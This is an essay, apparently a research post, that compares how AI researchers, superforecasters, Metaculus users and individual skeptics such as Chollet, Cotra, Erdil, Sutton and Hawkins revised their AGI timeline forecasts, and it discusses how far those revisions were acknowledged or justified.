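The date hardly changed between the 2019 and 2022 surveys, even though GPT-3 came out in that period. It then moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys, when ChatGPT came out. Other points on the curve moved by different amounts. The year of a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, while the year of a 90% chance moved from 2288 to 2186.

Some of the 13-year shift may have come from a change in who answered. The 2022 survey went to authors at two conferences, and the 2023 survey to authors at five conferences and a journal. About 15% replied in 2023, and people who think a lot about AGI may be more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

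### Every task or every job

The forecast for the automation of every *occupation* has been far less stable. The date for a 50% chance was 2138 in the 2016 survey, then moved 26 years later to 2164 in 2022 and 48 years earlier to 2116 in 2023. The date for a 10% chance barely moved, from 2036 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in 2023.

Mowshowitz asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether the respondents really expected people to build machines that could do every task and then "sit on that for several generations".

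The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. According to Grace and colleagues, the 774 people who got the occupation question in 2023 were first asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked to think of an existing job that would be among the last to go. They therefore had a job that was especially hard to automate in mind when they dated the automation of all jobs. People who got the question about tasks had no such example to consider and may have pictured a generally clever machine.

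AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and recommends quoting a range instead of a single median. With the questions combined, researchers gave a 20% chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Whether someone counts as a skeptic can depend on which forecasting question their date is compared with. For example, a prediction of AGI in 2100 would be 53 years later than the 2023 forecast for tasks but 16 years earlier than the forecast for jobs.

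### Doubts about scaling

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers about the field's future. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. LeCun and Marcus hold the same view as this majority, though they are often treated as dissenters for it.

The result is compatible with a median in the 2040s, because researchers can think that AGI needs new ideas and still expect someone to have them within 20 years. For the same reason, a critic's opinion of LLMs is a poor guide to when that critic expects AGI. Chollet, for example, has long thought that scaling alone is not enough, but he expects AGI in the early 2030s.

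### Superforecasters and Metaculus

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put AGI at 2081, about 20 years later than AI researchers did that year. The institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

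The panel's definition of AGI is a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote in the same article gives a stricter version, in which the system must outperform the best humans. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

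Both dates are conditional ("if that happens"), so the overall medians are later. With a 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall median is around 2057. A similar adjustment would put the superforecasters' median in the mid-2050s. These forecasts are also for when panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after someone builds it.

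People have misread this panel before. The institute first reported a 23% figure from the panel's 2025 results as the probability of a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would later say this scenario was the closest match to reality. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected its report after readers complained.

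Forecasters on Metaculus moved furthest. According to 80,000 Hours, their median forecast for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2031 by December 2024. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power still centred on the 2030s. Metaculus users choose to take part, and those who forecast AGI probably follow AI news closely.

### How the moves compare

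The table compares the proportion by which each wait for AGI shrank, rather than the number of years. The 23-year change from 2070 to 2047 cuts the remaining wait by about half, as does the four-year change from 2034 to 2030.

| Who | Period | Median date | Years left | Shortened by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, every task | 2016 to 2022 | 2061 to 2060 | 45 to 38 | 16% |
| AI researchers, every task | 2022 to 2023 | 2060 to 2047 | 38 to 24 | 37% |
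| Superforecasters | 2022 to 2026 | 2081 to about 2054 | 59 to about 28 | About 53% |
| Metaculus | 2020 to 2024 | About 2070 to 2031 | 50 to about 7 | About 86% |
| Cotra | 2020 to 2022 | 2050 to 2040 | 30 to 18 | 40% |
| Barnett | 2022 | About 2070 to 2047 | 48 to 25 | 48% |
| Chollet | 2024 to 2025 | About 2034 to 2030 | 10 to 5 | 50% |
| Erdil | 2023 to 2026 | 2063 to 2040 | 40 to 14 | 65% |

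The four individuals shortened their expected waits for AGI by 40% to 65%. AI researchers shortened theirs by 47% from 2016 to 2023, and superforecasters by about half. Only Metaculus changed by a clearly different amount. Chollet's figures are best guesses and may not be medians, but treating them as medians makes little difference here.

The individuals differ more in when they changed their dates. Cotra brought hers forward before ChatGPT, when the wider field had barely changed its forecast. Barnett changed his to 2047 within days of ChatGPT's release. The researchers' combined forecast reached the same year in 2023, though Barnett's date was for explosive economic growth. Chollet did not change his date until after o3.

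*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's latest median for "full automation" as 2040. In April 2025 he had said 2045 for remote work. If the new figure also covers physical work, he has moved by more than five years. Even his 2025 date was earlier than the panel's date of 2050 a year later, so he is a skeptic only by the standards of people who expect AGI very soon.

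He also gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI will start improving itself rapidly and become more competent than any human expert. A median of 2040 with the same chance every year would imply only about 10%. Much as in 2023, he concentrates his probability on a quick success and expects a long wait if that doesn't happen.

### Most forecasters were too slow

Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd, who wrote *The case for AGI by 2030*, also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September.

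The largest miss was also in mathematics, and Marcus shared it with most of the AI researchers who answered a survey in December 2024. The median estimate among the more than 1,000 respondents was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected it much sooner, and Marcus called the forecast Schmidt made in July 2025 "pure fantasy". OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

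Todd thinks many forecasts were too slow because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often put his own forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a sensible hedge at the time but turned out too slow because the faster trend continued.

People with late AGI dates predicted near-term AI progress about as well as people with earlier dates, at least in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups may expect similar benchmark scores next year but draw different conclusions from them.

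### The early forecasters moved later, then back

During 2025, some of the people with the earliest dates moved them later, including Kokotajlo, whose median moved to the end of 2030. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from his group, the AI Futures Project, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

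When Lifland and Kokotajlo first checked the AI 2027 scenario against events, the results also suggested a delay. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that the scenario's measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario placed in 2027, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

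The early forecasters had been moving their dates later while the skeptics moved theirs earlier, and if both trends had continued, the two groups would have met somewhere in the 2030s. But within months the early forecasters were moving their dates earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

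Kokotajlo had two main reasons for moving his dates earlier. He now estimated that the length of coding tasks AI could handle was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years of a person's work to one. The second change is a judgment about how much ability is enough, like the one behind much of Cotra's 2022 revision. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's dates became slightly earlier again in August.

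The biggest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

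Within a year, the group reversed the postponement that Marcus had welcomed. All its forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance of AI being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

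Not everyone with early dates went that far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them should have revised their dates months earlier, since METR had largely confirmed what AI companies were already saying about their own pace.

The two camps have still come closer together since 2023, almost entirely because Erdil changed his date. In November 2023 his date was 36 years later than Kokotajlo's, and by November 2026 the gap was about 13 years. Erdil's median came forward by 23 years over that period, while Kokotajlo moved away from 2027 and then returned to it. The events they are forecasting have changed slightly, so the size of the gap is approximate.

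Patel has moved in the same direction as Erdil. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. He had spent a year and a half arguing that AI models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are, and he still thinks they lack those abilities.

### Why the comparison is rough

Four people are too few to represent skeptics in general. Cotra, Barnett and Erdil also attracted attention partly because they gave late dates and explained them in detail. People chosen for extreme forecasts tend to give less extreme ones later, even if nothing has happened in between, because extreme answers are partly due to chance. Revisions also attract more attention than repeated forecasts, so the people whose changes are well documented may have changed more than most.

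Question wording makes every row of the table harder to interpret. In the 2023 survey, changing the question's format alone halved the predicted wait, a difference as large as most of the shifts in the table.

Surveys that sample different people each time can't show whether any individual changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is more informative, because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered the same question in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The superforecasters started more doubtful than the experts and moved about twice as far, which is weak evidence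 that doubters moved more during those nine months.

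## Which changes did the skeptics acknowledge?

Chollet, Cotra, Barnett and Erdil have all said publicly that they moved their dates for AGI or its economic effects closer. LeCun's estimate moved too, but he never said so, and neither did Richard Sutton or Jeff Hawkins, two critics of LLMs who each have their own plan for building intelligent machines. Marcus has only softened his doubts about early dates, while Brooks and Hanson have apparently kept their late dates.

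The years in brackets are when the person gave the date.

| Kind of change | Who | First date or bound | Latest date or bound | Stated reason | Called a change of mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged update | Chollet | About 2034 (2024) | 2030 to about 2033 (2026) | Models began to adapt to unfamiliar problems | Yes |
| Acknowledged update | Cotra | 2050 (2020) | Early 2030s (2026) | Less capable AI might be enough; agents improved quickly | Yes |
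| Acknowledged update | Barnett | About 2070 (by 2022) | 2045 or later (2025) | Language models reasoned better than he expected; less delay from regulation | Yes |
| Partly acknowledged update | Erdil | 2063 (2023) | 2040 (2026) | AI companies' revenue grew quickly | Yes for 40 years to 30, no for 30 to 20 |
| Unacknowledged shift | LeCun | Not before December 2028 (2023) | Possibly after the mid-2040s (2026) | None | No |
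| Unacknowledged shift | Sutton | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 (2015) | 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 (2026) | None | No |
| Unacknowledged shift | Hawkins | By December 2019 (2014) | By 2039, if others adopt his theory (2019) | None | No |
| Change of hedge only | Marcus | Probably 2030 or later (2022) | Probably 2030 or later, possibly by 2035 (2025) | None | No |
| No change | Brooks | 2200 (2018) | No new date | None | Only for his predictions as a whole |
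| No change | Hanson | Centuries away | Centuries away (second-hand, 2025) | None | No |

Booch, Etzioni, Ng, Besiroglu, Narayanan and Kapoor are not included because none of them has given two usable dates to compare. LeCun's first and latest statements are vague enough to be consistent with each other, so his shift appears only in the statements he made between them.

Three of the four people who acknowledged a change are forecasters who publish medians. Anyone can compare a new median with the old one, so these forecasters have little choice but to acknowledge a change, and their readers tend to admire them for updating. A critic who gives only an earliest or latest date can change their view a lot before anyone can prove it. The acknowledgements are therefore a poor guide to who has been most honest.

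### Which changes followed a release?

No skeptic is known to have changed their AGI date because of GPT-3 when it came out in 2020. Cotra had already seen GPT-3 when she published her first median forecast. Barnett did not decide that he had underestimated it until December 2022, after using ChatGPT.

ChatGPT prompted only one acknowledged update, Barnett's. Cotra published her ten-year revision four months before ChatGPT came out. Marcus first mentioned the end of the century two months after the release, but he was answering Booch and might have said the same a year before.

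The reasoning models had a clearer effect. Chollet shortened his estimate because of them. Cotra and Erdil also shortened theirs in early 2025, soon after o1 and o3, but Cotra cited the progress of AI agents and Erdil mainly cited revenue. Reasoning models may have contributed to both.

The timing of a change can be misleading about what prompted it. Chollet gave his new estimate in August 2025, eight months after o3's score on ARC-AGI. He had said in advance what score would impress him, and he named the new ability when he revised his date. LeCun began to sound more optimistic in October 2024, only one month after OpenAI released o1, but he was describing his own design and continued to say that LLMs would never reach human level.

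Some changes may also have followed a major release by coincidence. The six months after GPT-3, the six after ChatGPT and the six after o1 make up more than a quarter of the time between GPT-3's release and the end of 2025. If skeptics had changed their dates at random times, about one change in four would have come within six months of one of these releases.

### Evidence, definitions and peers

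New evidence is the most flattering reason to give for changing a date, and it is easy to claim afterwards. The claim is most convincing when people wrote down what they expected beforehand, as Chollet and Cotra both did. Cotra guessed how well agents would do on tests she was funding, and shortened her timelines when they beat her guess. Her 2022 revision doesn't meet that standard, because she wrote that most of it came from thinking and talking.

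A changed definition explains part of Cotra's 2022 revision. She lowered her bar for AI, which brought her date closer, though people usually accuse skeptics of raising it. Definitions don't explain Chollet's change, because he has kept his 2019 account of intelligence. Nor do they explain why Erdil took 20 years off his forecast for remote work between 2023 and 2025.

Some of the changes may reflect drift toward the opinions of peers. Nearly everyone Barnett followed was moving to earlier dates, and he openly counted this as evidence. That is reasonable if those people knew things he didn't. But suppose ten forecasters see the same benchmark result and each moves their date two years earlier because of it. If each then moves it another year because the other nine moved theirs, no new evidence supports the extra year.

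If peer influence were the main cause, skeptics outside the circle of people who regularly forecast AGI should have moved less. Brooks did, but Chollet halved his expected wait, about the same proportional cut as Barnett's, and gave a reason that others could check.

Marcus thinks his peers have been moving towards his view. *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (Marcus, 2025) lists the evidence from that year, including an Apple paper on the failures of reasoning models, a disappointing GPT-5, and an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, that AGI was a decade away. It also includes a message from Sutton, who thanked Marcus for criticising LLMs and agreed with him.

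The list combines two questions, whether LLMs lead to AGI and when AGI will come. Karpathy's ten-year estimate runs to 2035, a date Marcus had already declined to rule out. Sutton agreed with Marcus about LLMs, but six months earlier he had put the chance of human-like AI by 2030 at one in four.

### Richard Sutton's forecast

Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for pioneering *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He thinks machines should learn from their own experience, but LLMs learn mostly from what people have written. In a March 2025 interview with BetaKit, *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, he said he didn't think LLMs would lead to "full intelligence". He put the chance of someone creating human-like intelligence at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040.

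Sutton had given the same numbers ten years earlier. His slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never happen. He presented them at a conference in Puerto Rico, which the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) dates to January 2015.

Sutton's forecast became more optimistic when he repeated those numbers in 2025. If he had originally spread the 25% evenly over the years to 2030, about two-thirds of it covered the period before March 2025. If he had since learned only that nobody had built human-level AI, he should have lowered his estimates to about 10% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

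He had reasons to be more hopeful. His 2015 slides extended a trend in the strength of Go programs and projected a computer world champion in 2025. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used reinforcement learning, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. GPT-3, ChatGPT and the first reasoning models also appeared between his two forecasts. But since he didn't say anything had changed, we can't tell which of these, if any, offset the lost time.

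In July 2026 he gave a lower figure for 2030. Jin (2026), in the Chinese news report *When Will the “Era of Experience” Have Its ChatGPT Moment?*, quotes him as giving a 10% chance that people will understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. He called this his standard prediction, which doesn't suggest that he had changed his mind.

Sutton's 2015 slides defined creating human-level AI as understanding the principles of intelligence well enough to design beings as intelligent as ourselves, so his forecast for understanding intelligence also bears on when it might be built. If the understanding has to come first, a 10% chance of having it by 2030 means at most a 10% chance of building human-level AI by then. The 16 months since his BetaKit interview would have lowered 25% only to about 19%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about 2030. He was still slightly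 more hopeful than in 2015, because the passage of time alone would have cut his original figures to roughly 8% and 39%.

Sutton gave less precise answers on the same day. *AI Must Evolve on Its Own Like a Baby* (Hu, 2026) reports that he said AGI might take five, ten or even 20 years. In an interview Jin published that evening, Sutton described 2040 as the industry's median estimate and said the true date could be ten years earlier or 20 years later. He also said he was somewhat disappointed with the past eight years, because companies had concentrated on human data and neglected learning from experience. That would be a good reason to lower his figure for 2030, but he didn't connect the two.

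He doubts LLMs, yet he has given AGI the same substantial chance of arriving by 2030 since 2015. Confidence in his own research may not explain those odds. He told BetaKit that he and his colleagues had "a working plan", meaning the Alberta Plan, a 12-stage outline they published in 2022, but his odds didn't rise after he wrote it.

Sutton's 2015 slides also give broader reasons to expect human-level AI, namely that economic incentives will push people towards it and that nobody is likely to stop them. A graph after the forecast shows the computing power that $1,000 buys doubling every 18 months. At that pace, $1,000 would buy about a thousand times as much in 2030 as in 2015. But Sutton already had his own plan, in which robots would learn to predict and control what they sense, so faith in reinforcement learning may still have influenced his numbers.

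Sutton's more recent behaviour doesn't look like salesmanship. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported his departure from the company Keen five days before he gave the 10% figure. He was raising money for his new company, Oak Lab, at the time, and an early date would have helped him. LeCun's dates also got later after he founded a company.

Sutton thinks LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. This doesn't imply a date for AGI, because the other three-quarters could take five years or fifty years.

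### Four incompatible methods

Hawkins is a better example of someone whose date depends on his own research. He created the Palm Pilot, an early handheld computer, and later co-founded Numenta, which studies the *neocortex*, the outer layer of the brain, to build intelligent machines. 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014) covers a speech he gave in California that December. Gospel Herald's *Palm Computing and Numenta Founder Jeff Hawkins Says True Machine Intelligence* quotes him as saying that Numenta would "finish this off in less than five years".

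In 2019, as his earlier deadline approached, Hawkins gave a much longer one. He said in a podcast interview that solving intelligence was "definitely" less than 20 years away if he could persuade AI researchers to take up his ideas over the next five years. If he failed, he didn't know how long it would take, but he said it wouldn't be 50 years. When he had asked visiting neuroscientists how long it would take to understand the neocortex, they had typically said 50 to 100 years, but he thought he had already made the main breakthrough.

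*Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, a listener's summary of the interview, warns that so many people claim to understand the brain that no one person's claim deserves much weight. The listener still came to think it slightly more likely that brain-like AGI will arrive soon.

The AI industry spent most of the next five years on LLMs, so Hawkins's condition appears not to have been met. In an early 2025 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he was confident in his theory but said he had only parts of the answer to how the brain represents abstract ideas.

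LeCun, Chollet, Sutton and Hawkins all think AGI needs something besides a larger LLM, but they disagree about what. LeCun wants a world model that makes abstract predictions. Chollet wants AI to search for short programs that explain what it has seen. Sutton wants an agent that sets itself problems and learns to solve them, and Hawkins wants machines that learn about objects by moving around them, as he thinks the neocortex does.

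Some people who doubt that AGI is near cite this disagreement as a reason to doubt all four researchers. They argue that if only one method can be the key, at least three of the four are wrong about how to build AGI, and that a method that won't work is a bad reason to expect AGI soon.

This is a strong objection to anyone who is very confident in one method. If each of the four gave his own method a 50% chance of producing AGI within ten years, and only one could be right, the chances would add up to an impossible 200%. But if each gave his method a more modest 12%, the total would be 48%, and they could reasonably agree that there is a nearly even chance that one of them will succeed.

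Chollet is modest about his own work, reportedly giving his laboratory a 10% to 15% chance of success, and Sutton's odds don't clearly depend on his plan. LeCun's and Hawkins's early dates are easier to question because they assume that the two men's own ideas will work. LeCun has at least said that five to ten years would require everything to go well, which he thinks almost certainly won't happen.

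The four methods may also have more in common than the objection implies. In his interview with Jin and other journalists, Sutton named LeCun's company among several new firms that focus on learning from experience. According to Hu, Sutton dislikes world models that only simulate low-level physics, and wants one that could predict whether you would be happy if you took a certain job. Fortune reports that LeCun's world models are also meant to work with objects and concepts. Both men want a machine that predicts the results of its actions in abstract terms and uses those predictions to plan. If AGI combines several of these methods, each researcher will have been partly right.

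An early date can also be correct even if the method the forecaster expected to produce AGI fails. If a descendant of today's LLMs becomes AGI in 2031, Chollet's forecast will have been good despite his doubts about LLMs.

### Moving the goalposts

People often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts by replacing a test with a harder one as soon as AI passes it. ARC-AGI is probably the best example. Chollet argued in a 2019 paper that the test allowed "fair general intelligence comparisons" between AI systems and people. The announcement of the 2024 prize described a solution as on the critical path towards AGI. A month after o3's high score, Chollet wrote that passing showed little about how close a system was to a human. By March 2026 there were two harder versions of the test.

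Chollet's defenders say these statements are consistent. The line about the critical path was Knoop's, and a system can take a necessary step towards AGI while still being far from it. They could also point out that rejecting a flawed test is different from changing a forecast, since researchers should replace a test when they find it is too narrow or too easy to pass by memorising.

A skeptic's credibility depends on whether they revise their forecast when AI passes their test. Chollet revised his after o3. Barnett conceded his 2022 bet even though he had come to think he had chosen nearly all of its items badly.

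A skeptic who uses this defence, that passing a test is no evidence about AGI, should also withdraw any argument that relied on models failing it. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, and thinks current models have a 60% chance of passing the test if AGI is coming by then and a 10% chance if it isn't. Their estimate should fall to 10% if the models fail and rise to 60% if they pass. They can't accept the decrease and refuse the increase.

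This criticism applies more to Marcus than to Chollet, because newer GPT models solved most of the problems he had used as evidence against older ones. He can say that the problems were only symptoms of a deeper weakness, and that solving them is weak evidence that it has gone. But then the earlier failures were also weak evidence of that weakness. He has never published a median date for AGI, so nobody can check whether those results changed his estimate.

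Marcus does make other predictions that people can check. In July 2026 Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, praised him for this, while another commentator in the exchange criticized his confidence. Marcus wrote down the five tasks in his 2029 bet and agreed on ten with Brundage, so others will be able to tell whether he was right. But he has been too certain at times, as when he called Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy".
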